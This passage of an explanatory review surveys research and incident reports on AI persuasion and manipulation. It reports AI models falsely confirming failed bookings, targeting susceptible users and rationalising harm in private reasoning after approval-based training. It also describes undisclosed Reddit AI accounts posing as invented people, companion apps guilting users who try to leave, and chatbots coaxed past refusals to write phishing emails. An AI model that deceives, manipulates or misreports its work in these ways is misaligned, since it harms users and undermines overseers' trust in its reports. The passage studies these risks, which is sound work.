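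Users partly noticed the bias in the main experiment. They were slightly more likely than the control group to call the chatbot biased, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they trusted it about as much and sent about as many messages. Velez and colleagues argue that a company wanting a larger effect would need its chatbot to raise politics more often or argue harder, which would make the bias easier to notice. In May 2025, for example, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, including some about baseball, and the press was writing about it within weeks.

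The experiment could overstate or understate the effects outside the laboratory. The researchers paid people to keep talking and picked a subject on which people are easy to persuade, so a similar campaign on immigration would probably achieve less. But they changed only the system prompt, and a determined company could also train its model to persuade. Participants also knew that they were in a study and that they might encounter persuasive material.

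### How many people would have to listen

A propagandist who controls a chatbot has a choice between a weak method that needs nobody's agreement and a strong one that works only on people willing to discuss politics. Suppose that a share *p* of users accepts an open conversation and shifts by the 21 points in the experiment, and that nobody else changes. The average shift across all users is then

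21 × *p* percentage points.

Open persuasion matches the covert effect of 1 point if about 5% of users (1/21) agree to talk, and does more if the share is higher. This break-even share is rough. It is about 9% (0.034/0.36) on the attitude scale, and about 18% (3.7/21) using the upper end of the margin of error for the covert vote effect.

Real campaigns may not get even 5% of voters to respond. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used AI chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% of the voters it targeted responded. If every response had led to a conversation as effective as the one in the experiment, the average shift across all targeted voters would have been 21 × 0.017, or about 0.4 points. People can easily ignore texts from strangers, however, and more of them might talk to an assistant they already use every day.

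The calculation leaves out how long the effects last. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how long either effect lasted. In other studies, similar effects faded: the social media pilot's fell to about a sixth in nine weeks, and that of the AI that beat the debating champions fell to about a seventh after five to ten months. If covert and open effects fade at the same rate, the break-even share stays the same. But a chatbot that someone uses daily can repeat its hints until polling day, while a campaign may get only one conversation.

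The calculation also assumes that the people who agree to talk are typical. Velez and colleagues expect people who raise politics with a chatbot to be more politically engaged than average, and such people's views are usually harder to change. If their views moved only half as far, the break-even share would double to about 10%. But a campaign can choose its targets. A close election may depend on a few thousand undecided voters, and an average over all users is a poor guide to how they would respond.

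Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared the cost of persuading a voter through chatbots and through ordinary campaigning, taking into account both whether voters receive a message and whether they accept it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, gives their estimates as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for AI and $100 for traditional methods, including the price of reaching people. At those prices, $1 million would persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 voters instead of 10,000. The saving is modest even though AI conversations themselves are so cheap, presumably because a campaign still has to pay for people's attention.

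### Undisclosed AI comments on a Reddit forum

People on some websites ask for arguments, so a persuader doesn't have to win their attention first. Users of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView post an opinion, ask others to challenge it, and award a symbol called a delta to a reply that changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had AI accounts reply to these posts without telling anyone. They summarised the results in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

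The researchers assigned each post at random to one of three conditions. Generic replies drew only on the post itself. Personalised replies also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their posting history. Community-aligned replies came from a model the researchers had trained on past comments that had earned deltas. In every condition, the system drafted 16 replies and a judge model picked the best.

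Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and community-aligned ones 9%, compared with 3% for human replies. The rate for personalised replies would have put an account in the 99th percentile of the forum's regular commenters. The one-point gap between personalised and generic replies fits the laboratory finding that personal data adds little to persuasiveness.

The comparison with human replies is less reliable because the researchers did not assign posts to people at random. Their system skipped posts that required recent knowledge, and they dropped posts that had since been deleted, which left 478 of the original 1,061. The 3% figure also covers every direct human reply, however casual. A delta comes from someone who asked to hear the other side, and it doesn't show whether the new opinion lasted.

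The accounts also lied about who was writing. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to classify 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release them. The AI claimed an identity, such as a profession or nationality, in 43% of the comments and appealed to personal experience in 65%. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. All three conditions allowed such claims, so the experiment can't show how much of the AI's success was due to deception.

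The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and many people objected. Nobody had consented to take part, the forum's rules prohibited AI-generated comments, and the system had profiled people from their old posts. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University argued that the experiment had harmed the forum, which depends on people trusting that they are talking to other people.

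The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. According to the moderators, the university formally warned the lead researcher but considered the risks minimal and would not block publication. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers* reports that the researchers then decided not to publish, and that the university's ethics committee had recommended changes to the experiment but could not enforce them.

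Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, considers the Zurich experiment unethical but says this made it more realistic, because people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion won't follow research ethics either. Linch notes that in a similar test by OpenAI, in which paid raters judged the arguments, GPT-4o reached only about the 78th percentile of human performance. The Zurich accounts did much better, but they used several models and posted the best of 16 drafts, so realism isn't the only possible explanation.

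### A month of companionship

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised trials on how people become attached to a chatbot. Researchers from AISI and the University of Oxford ran the trials with 3,534 British participants.

The researchers made five versions of the open model Llama 3.1 70B, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. They did this with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. The trait was relationship-seeking, which included humour, simulated emotion and claims of personal experience. In the main trial, 2,028 people each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people each had a single conversation.

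People came to like the warm versions less but grew more attached to them. In the first session, they rated these versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the versions that avoided closeness, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth session. Over the month, people with the warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, by 6 points on average. This sadness rose most in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. They also felt less and less understood. Attachment was strongest with moderate warmth. Four weeks of conversation had no detectable benefit for people's psychological or social health.

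*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. This is weaker evidence of cause and effect than a randomised trial would give, because unhappy people may be more likely to keep using a companion. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants completed the second survey.

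Neither project tested whether a system could steer the people who had become attached to it. Kirk and colleagues came closest with a measure of reliance, which included acting on the chatbot's advice. Warm versions raised it by about 3 points, and talking about personal matters instead of politics raised it by almost 9. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on AISI's research, Gausen (2025) argues that influence accumulates with repeated exposure. The covert persuasion experiment offers little support for this, since its weekly surveys showed no sign of a growing effect. But its chatbot was very different from a companion that someone talks to every evening. It was an ordinary assistant that mentioned basic income to each person only a few times.

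### Scarce attention and missing effects

Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive outside experiments as it is in them, the results should be visible by now. Campaigns in the 2026 midterms spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, with Republicans responsible for about 90% of the spending. If the advertisements had persuaded voters, they should have produced a late swing towards Republicans that the polls partly missed. Instead, Republicans lost heavily, and the polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. The foreign influence campaigns that OpenAI has detected also reached only small audiences. Tadepalli thinks AI is less persuasive outside experiments because participants have already agreed to pay attention, whereas most voters have not.

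Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, agrees that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Linch reaches a similar conclusion with less confidence. In the October article, Linch gives the apparent lack of real-world effects more weight than experiments in contrived settings, and so rates current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in a broad sense.

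The election results are weak evidence for this view. AI-made advertisements differ from conversations with an AI, and too many things affect an election to isolate the influence of one kind of advertising. If AI had moved the vote one point towards the Republicans, polls that were wrong by four points would not have revealed it. The low response to the text messages is better evidence, because it directly measures how hard it is to get people to respond, a step that laboratory experiments skip.

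Small effects can also go unnoticed because almost nobody is measuring them. Velez and colleagues needed thousands of participants, a control group and their own chatbot service to detect a shift of 0.034 standard deviations, and they found no effect in any of their seven weekly surveys. If a company gave a popular chatbot similar instructions, outsiders would have no unbiased version to compare it with. The researchers note that even an effect this small could matter in a close election. The lack of visible effects is stronger evidence against large ones, since a method that reliably shifted the vote by 21 points would be hard to miss.

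Bias may be easier to find in what a chatbot writes than in what its users believe. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could repeatedly ask chatbots the same questions and check whether the answers become more political. This would be less likely to detect instructions aimed at particular users, because the auditors might never receive the biased answers.

Scarce attention is less of an obstacle to someone who needs only a few successes. A party has to persuade thousands of people, most of whom don't want to talk, but a fraudster can write to a million and ignore everyone who doesn't answer. If 1.7% replied, as they did to the campaign's texts, and one in a thousand of those lost their savings, the fraudster would have 17 victims. The average effect across all recipients would be too small for any survey to detect.

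Putting pressure on one official requires even less reach, because an official whose department uses an AI assistant already reads the assistant's output. Field experiments on average opinion can't rule out such harm or show how likely it is.

*Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026), a later article for Forethought, is mainly about future systems. Linch thinks AI's powers of manipulation are still within the human range but could soon exceed those of the most persuasive people. Scarce attention would still limit a system that was only better at arguing, because it would need someone to listen. But Linch also counts capturing attention and building relationships as persuasion, and a system that improved at those would find listeners more easily.

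## Recorded use of AI by people who set out to manipulate

Developers, security companies and public bodies have documented many cases of people using AI systems to mislead others. These people were pursuing their own aims, and their targets had not consented, as participants in an experiment would. Investigators usually see what someone asked a model to write but seldom learn what happened to the people who read it.

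*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sorts the evidence about any kind of misuse into three stages. *Plausibility* is whether a system can do the harmful thing at all, which testers usually find out by trying to make it do so. *Performance* is how well, reliably and cheaply the system does it, and whether it improves on what a wrongdoer already has. A model that repeats what anyone can find with a search engine adds little. *Observed use* is whether people do use a system this way and, if so, in what form, how often and who is responsible.

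Records of actual use matter because experts often guess wrong about what their adversaries will do. In the 1980s, American officials worried that publishing encryption source code would help the Soviet Union break into US networks. The problem that emerged instead was that criminals encrypted their files and messages to avoid detection.

### Influence operations

An influence operation is an attempt to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes one operation run from Russia and another run from Iran. OpenAI had banned the ChatGPT accounts that both used.

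The Russian operators targeted Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that they mostly used ChatGPT to write reports on their activities for an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them produce campaign material with it. But they also had it write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). Some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

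The campaign centred on an organisation built by people, the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The operators appear to have controlled it through an invented woman called Mia Clark. It recruited local staff, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Much of what it published was the staff's own research, done in good faith.

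One episode involved several groups of people who had been misled. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they had emailed schools in Lima, posing as the regional education authority, and told them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist many Poles are hostile to. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. However, OpenAI warns that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. They were reporting to a boss, which gave them a reason to exaggerate.

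The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched editors articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Nearly 100 articles appeared under these names in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles and draft the pitches. Darren Linvill, who studies online propaganda at Clemson University, told the American broadcaster NPR that this help made the language sound authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which few people liked, viewed or answered.

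Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) had described a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be based in Israel and published an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. The operators had ChatGPT write social media posts promoting the institute and told it to remove any sign that the authors were Russian. OpenAI's models did not produce the website itself. OpenAI sampled 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copies of other people's work, sometimes under the wrong name. Another article revealed its Russian origins by calling Germany's former "traffic-light" government the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light. The operators evidently needed fluent English, which ChatGPT could supply.

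OpenAI rates the reach of influence campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* explains that a Category 1 campaign stays within one community or platform, while a Category 6 campaign triggers a policy response or other concrete action, such as violence. A Category 4 campaign reaches established media, and it moves to Category 5 if prominent people then amplify it.

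| Campaign | Main uses of ChatGPT | The rest of the work | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian front in Latin America | Internal reports, some fake documents and scripts | A research centre with real staff, stories planted in the press | 5 |
| Iranian articles | Polishing articles, drafting pitches | Seven invented journalists | 4 |
| Iranian comments | Writing the comments | Posting them | 2 |
| International Burke Institute | Posts, replies and logos | A website of copied articles and an index | Low 3 |

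The Russian campaign was the first that OpenAI had placed in Category 5. None of the five earlier operations that Dark Reading describes had scored above 2. The ratings apply to whole campaigns, so the higher score doesn't measure how much more dangerous ChatGPT has become. In the campaign that spread furthest, the model mostly did office work. Where it wrote the public material from start to finish, as with the Iranian comments, hardly anyone noticed. OpenAI's explanation is that campaigns do better when they get material into real news outlets than when they rely on fake accounts, a pattern it sees across the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) had already reported a Chinese actor placing long anti-American articles in mainstream Latin American outlets.

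An outlet's reach also doesn't show how many people it persuaded. One of the outlets that ran the Iranian articles had almost two million Facebook followers, but nobody knows how many of them read an article or believed it. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

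There is no doubt that AI could be used in influence operations and that it has been, but evidence of how well it works in them is lacking. Goldstein and Sastry describe one field experiment that provides some. Kreps and Kriner sent letters to 7,132 American state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model, and the legislators' offices answered the machine-written ones only a few per cent less often. Someone could therefore fake a wave of letters from constituents fairly cheaply. But no one has measured how much AI adds to a campaign like the Russian one, which would require knowing how the same operators would have done without it. OpenAI considers both October campaigns very similar to those from before AI, with some of the work made easier.

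### What a developer can and cannot see

Nearly all of these records come from AI companies investigating their own customers. After automated filters or investigators flag an account, the investigators read its prompts and the model's replies, then search the internet for the model's output. They then ban the account and may publish the case. The Burke Institute investigation began with a few AI-generated posts and led back to the website.

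An AI company's logs only cover what people do on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) acknowledges that people may use different models at different points in the same operation. The October 2025 edition describes operators, probably based in Russia, who had ChatGPT write prompts that seemed meant for other companies' video generators. OpenAI could see the prompts, but it would have had to find the videos elsewhere. If someone runs an open model on their own computer, there may be no company log, and investigators have to rely on leaks, criminal forums and whatever the operation leaves in public.

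A refusal can look like a success in these reports even if it stopped nothing. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user also asked it to edit status reports on a much wider set of covert operations. OpenAI took the status reports as evidence of a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent. Those operations evidently didn't depend on ChatGPT's help to plan them.

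Investigators also count only the cases they detect, so a rise in reported cases may mean more misuse or better detection. Goldstein and Sastry point out that undetected cases may differ systematically from detected ones. If so, collecting more public cases could make the picture less accurate. Clumsy operators are probably overrepresented among those caught. When Goldstein and Sastry wrote in 2024, no outside body was checking whether companies catch the misuse they look for.

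Effects on individual people are especially hard to trace. One campaign used an X account called Focus Lens News. OpenAI rated the campaign's public posts at the low end of Category 2 but said it had too little evidence to assess its "social engineering", meaning attempts to deceive particular people into giving up information or access. A private message that fools one official could do far more damage than a public post, but it leaves no visible counts of views and shares.

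Finally, the company decides what to publish and has its own interests. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese accounts that tried to influence American arguments about AI, including those about data centres and OpenAI itself. OpenAI's description may be entirely accurate, but a company publicly criticised over such matters benefits from showing that some of the criticism is foreign propaganda.

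Independent reporting can change how a case looks. OpenAI did not name the outlets that had published the Iranian articles, but NPR identified two of them. One was the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where members can post without staff review. An article posted there would still add to a count of published articles, even though no editor had approved it.

### Fraud and false job applicants

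OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network operating from Cambodia that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. Its members typed some requests into ChatGPT by hand and also ran an automated chatbot to draw the targets in. OpenAI called the combination unusual. In most of the scams it has documented, people run the conversation themselves and use the model for specific tasks, such as translating a message or making it sound more natural.

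CyberScoop, a computer security news site, reports that people who use AI to manipulate others range from individuals refining their own schemes to what OpenAI considers probable organised crime. One scam centre, probably in Myanmar, used ChatGPT for office work as well as for fraud.

Figures for the total amount of AI-assisted fraud are poor. Police and consumer agencies rely largely on complaints, and victims can rarely tell whether a person or a program wrote the messages. Any total therefore includes some cases where the victim wrongly suspected AI and misses others where nobody suspected it. OpenAI estimated in its October 2025 report that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them. This is only partly reassuring, because a scammer can send one well-written message to thousands of people, while a person who checks a suspicious text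 protects only one.

False job applicants seek a salary and access to a company's internal systems. Google's threat intelligence group reported in *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) that North Korean users had asked its Gemini model to draft cover letters, look up typical salaries and answer questions about jobs on LinkedIn. Google linked this to North Korea's practice of placing its IT workers in Western companies under false identities. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) also covers deceptive employment schemes in which users mass-produced résumés and invented personas.

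The deception here is about who the applicant is. A cover letter for a false identity may describe the required skills accurately, and the person behind it may do the work well. The misuse is hard for a model to detect because honest applicants ask for the same help. Schemes are easier to identify from patterns across many requests, such as one account writing applications for a dozen different people, but an employer who receives only one of those applications can't see the pattern.

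In September 2025, Reuters published one of the few controlled tests of chatbot-written fraud, which it ran with Harvard University researcher Fred Heiding. The reporters asked six well-known chatbots to write phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into clicking a harmful link or revealing private details. The chatbots sometimes refused, but often complied when the reporters coaxed them or claimed to be doing research or writing a novel. Reuters then tested nine of the emails on 108 older volunteers, using harmless links.

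About 12 of the 108 volunteers (11%) clicked. Five of the nine emails drew at least one click. Meta AI wrote two of them, Grok two and Claude one. These numbers are too small to rank the chatbots, and Reuters did not design the test to do so. Even the overall click rate is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 18%.

The test showed that ordinary chatbots with their normal safeguards can write emails that fool people. Reuters did not send human-written emails to a comparison group, so the 11% figure can't show whether the chatbots made the fraud more effective, and clicking on a link is only the first step towards losing money. As in other experiments, consenting to take part may also have affected how wary the volunteers were. But for a criminal who writes poor English, an email only as good as a competent human's would be an improvement, and a chatbot would produce it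 in seconds.

### Recruitment by extremist groups

In February 2026, the UN's counter-terrorism chief said that terrorist groups increasingly use AI to radicalise and recruit people and deliberately target the young, according to Global Issues' *Intensifying ISIL threat highlights need to step up counter-terrorism measures* (2026). In September, Natalia Gherman, who heads the executive directorate of the Security Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee, told the Council that extremists look for vulnerable young people on social media and in gaming environments. Xinhua's *Terrorism becomes more fragmented and diffuse* (2026) reports that she linked advances in AI and automated content to greater "speed, scale, and precision".

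Her office published a report on terrorist propaganda the same day, summarised in Global Issues' *Terrorist propaganda is outpacing global efforts to stop it, UN report finds* (2026). The directorate found that terrorist groups now use propaganda throughout their operations, including to recruit fighters, raise money and govern territory, and that they adapt it faster than governments can change their laws. It lists AI among the emerging trends, along with gaming platforms and footage of extreme violence. The examples are more concrete for games than for AI. Groups have designed their own first-person shooters and modified existing games to carry their message.

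*Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025), a study from outside the UN, described more limited use. It found that several groups had experimented with generative AI, mainly to improve things they already did, but that adoption had been relatively slow even though governments had been warning about it for three years. Both accounts may be right, since use can be increasing and still be uncommon. The study was also written a year before the directorate's report, so some of the difference may reflect changes during that year.

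Neither UN official said how many recruits AI had helped win over, and that number would be very hard to obtain. A recruiter can move a promising contact into a private chat and use a model there without leaving a public trace. Even a recruit who later talks to the police may not know which messages AI wrote.

Of the three stages, only plausibility is well established for recruitment. Goldstein and Sastry mention work from as early as 2020 suggesting that language models could write extremist recruiting material. Evidence of observed use comes mostly from statements by officials, who have good reason to warn early and may know of cases they can't discuss. There is almost no evidence on performance, because no ethics committee would let researchers try to recruit people to a terrorist group. The closest substitute is the finding that a chatbot can raise belief in a conspiracy theory, but joining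 an armed group is a much bigger step than believing a theory.

### Companion apps that discourage leaving

A company can also build manipulation into its own product. Threat reports are unlikely to record this, because developers write them about customers who break their rules, and in this case the company makes the rules. But anyone with an account can see how the product behaves.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) collected the replies of six popular companion apps to 1,200 farewells and found one of six manipulative tactics in 37% of them. Some replies made users feel guilty for leaving or hinted that they would miss something. Others ignored the goodbye or described the companion physically holding the user back. One of the apps, designed to support well-being, used none of these tactics, so a companion app can work without them.

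The researchers then ran experiments in which 3,300 American adults chatted with an AI companion and received either a manipulative or a neutral reply when they said goodbye. Manipulative replies increased activity in the app after the farewell by up to 14 times. Because most people leave right after saying goodbye, a few extra messages are enough to produce a ratio that large.

People stayed partly out of curiosity, especially when the app hinted that it had something to tell them, and partly out of anger, because they wanted to object. They did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. Participants who noticed the manipulation said they would be more likely to abandon the app and speak badly of it, most of all when the reply was needy or controlling.

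This evidence is better than any that exists for the covert campaigns. The audit of real apps shows that such manipulation is plausible and that it occurs, and the randomised experiments measure how well it works compared with a neutral reply. The harm they measured is small, a few unwanted minutes for an adult who had known the companion for about 15 minutes. The experiments did not include people who had talked to the same companion every night for a year, who might find it much harder to leave.

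The replies alone can't show whether the companies intended this behaviour. An operator that only asked a model for longer conversations, or trained it on whichever replies had kept past users in the app, could get these farewells without anyone deciding that the app should sound hurt.

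## Tests of whether models manipulate without being told to

To measure how often a model manipulates people without being instructed to, researchers have to control what they tell it. Akbulut and colleagues partly did this by giving Gemini a covert goal but no instruction to manipulate. Others have left out the covert goal too, or have altered a model's training to see how its behaviour changes.

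### Persuasion attempts with and without orders

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation (APE), which measures whether a model tries to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds. An attempt is any content that seems meant to shape, reinforce or change what someone believes or intends to do. The test has 600 claims, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, weakening human control over AI, and plainly harmful acts such as joining a terrorist group. One model plays a user who hardly believes the claim, the model under test replies, and a third model judges whether the reply is an attempt to persuade.

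In the original version of APE, the system prompt tells the model to persuade the user, so the test measures whether the model obeys a hostile instruction. According to *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, an update from FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the test, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and two Gemini models tried to persuade users almost every time on controversial and conspiratorial topics in August 2025. On plainly harmful topics, even the most cautious model tried about a quarter of the time. FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that attempts fell sharply in GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro after the researchers showed their results to the developers. In the next round of tests, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 made almost no attempts on plainly harmful topics, whereas Gemini 3 Pro complied with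 nearly every request.

In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) removed the instruction to persuade and counted how often a model still argued for the claims. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and altered it in two ways.

Chang and colleagues first steered the model by pushing its internal activity towards evil, towards flattering agreement and towards making things up. They also steered it towards persuasion itself, using examples from APE. None of this reliably produced more unprompted persuasion, and in several categories the rate fell slightly. No steered version argued for a plainly harmful act.

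The second was fine-tuning, further training that changes the model's weights. The researchers trained one version on answers written for an evil character, and another on about 1,000 arguments for harmless claims, after removing the deceptive ones. The table gives the share of first replies in which the model argued for the claim without being told to.

| Topic | Before training | After "evil" answers | After harmless persuasion |
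|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 70% | 59% |
| Weakening human control over AI | 25% | 59% | 33% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 82% | 4% |

The last column matters more in practice because companies might well train sales assistants or health coaches on honest persuasion. In one example, a user condemned kidnapping and torture, and the model replied that such extreme measures might sometimes be necessary to protect others. These replies were still rare, and the increase on conspiracy theories was much larger.

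Some scores are hard to interpret because only arguments *for* a claim count. The rate of persuasion attempts on controversial issues hardly changed after the harmless training (78% before, 77% after), but the model may have started arguing against more of the claims. After the "evil" training, attempts on harmless facts dropped from 91% to 6%. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model was persuading users of falsehoods, though a model that simply agreed with a doubtful user would get the same score. They tested only one small model and did not check the automated judge's ratings against human ratings. That check would have been useful because the judge found attempts to promote conspiracy theories in almost a quarter of the original model's replies.

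### How the task changes the result

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) examined whether a model that manipulates in one setting also does so in others. They ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B through 13,590 scenarios in six environments. In every environment, they varied the instructions from a ban on manipulation to explicit permission. They also varied the incentive and the difficulty, meaning how much the model needed manipulation to succeed.

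| Environment | What the model does | What the researchers measured | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Splits 100 tokens according to the value each side states | Overstating its own value by more than 10% | Incentive |
| Debate | Argues the false side before three AI jurors | Moving the jurors at least 10 points | Difficulty |
| Village commons | Decides how much to pay into a shared pool | Share of its tokens held back | Framing |
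| Sales | Answers a buyer's five factual questions | Misleading or false answers | Difficulty |
| Committee | Rates candidates while secretly tied to one | Extra points for that candidate | Difficulty |
| Inbox triage | Sorts a manager's email under hidden pressure to bury a topic | How much more often it buries that topic than others | Framing |

The researchers ranked the models in each of the first five environments and calculated the correlation between each pair of rankings, where 1 means the rankings match, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one reverses the other. The average correlation was 0.055. The model that manipulated most in the debate manipulated least in sales.

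This is a good reason not to sum up a model's manipulativeness in one number, but it is weaker evidence that models have no general tendency to manipulate. With only six models, a single correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, and none exceeded 0.55. The measures also capture very different things. A model that holds back tokens is selfish but may not mislead anyone, and how far a model moves jurors reflects its effectiveness more than its tendency to manipulate. The rankings also come from the condition that explicitly permitted manipulation, and models may behave differently unprompted.

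Zaman and colleagues found that difficulty mattered most when the model had to misrepresent facts, while framing or incentives mattered most when it could misstate its own position or take a manipulative action. They inferred this pattern from the first five environments and correctly predicted that framing would matter most in the sixth. In that environment, Claude buried almost no messages, even when it was allowed to. Llama buried messages on the unwanted topic more often than other messages, by about 20 percentage points when its instructions forbade this and 72 points when they allowed it.

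Telling a model that its performance depended on a result had little effect unless the rules of the game changed too. In bargaining, where the penalty for a false valuation could exceed the gain, the five models that reason before answering almost stopped lying once the penalty was high enough. Llama, the only model that doesn't reason first, hardly changed. An operator who mentions sales targets may therefore encourage manipulation less than one might fear, though the researchers used only one wording for most conditions.

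### How training for approval can teach deception

A sentence in a prompt may have little effect, but training changes the model itself. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings, and some of those ratings come from ordinary users who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Suppose that an assistant tries to book a flight and the booking system returns an error, which the user can't see:

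1. The model's replies vary a little by chance. Most report the error, but a few say that the flight is booked.
2. Users who hear about the error are annoyed and press thumbs-down. Those who believe they have a ticket press thumbs-up.
3. Training makes replies like the approved ones more likely.
4. The next batch therefore contains more false confirmations, which earn more approval, and the cycle repeats.

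Nobody asks for a lie at any stage, and the model needs no prior wish to deceive.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this process with simulated users. The starting model was a safety-trained version of Llama 3 8B that almost always behaved well. Within a few rounds it learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when users wanted to hear that. Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest more than three times the size, changed in similar ways.

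The model also learned to single out the users on whom manipulation worked. Williams and colleagues found this when 2% of users were susceptible. The model identified them from the background information they gave, even when it didn't describe them as gullible, and treated everyone else properly. To see why training favours this, suppose that 98 of every 100 users approve only of sound advice, while the other 2 approve only when the chatbot encourages a bad habit. A chatbot that always gives sound advice pleases 98 users, but one that can tell the two groups apart can please all 100.

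Manipulation that targets only the 2% of users who are susceptible is hard to detect by sampling conversations, since 98% of them would look fine. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the model trained with 2% susceptible users and the original model.

Two remedies helped less than the researchers had expected. Mixing in ordinary safety training, even as three-quarters of the data, hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to screen out harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking task, screening stopped the trained model from falsely claiming success, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the screening model was less likely to flag.

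When Williams and colleagues let one of the models write out its reasoning in private, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. This suggests that reading a model's reasoning is an unreliable way to detect manipulation. It doesn't settle whether the model was planning to manipulate anyone, because written reasoning may not reflect what drives a model's answers.

### Rewarding a changed mind

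A company that wants a model to negotiate or sell may reward it directly for changing people's minds. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, studied what this does, using records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. The model under training played the prosecutor and had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could tell when it invented something. Another model played a juror, who stated the probability of voting to convict after each of three exchanges. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was

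final probability − initial probability.

For example, if the juror went from 0.1 to 0.8, the prosecutor earned 0.7. The reward did not depend on how the prosecutor achieved this.

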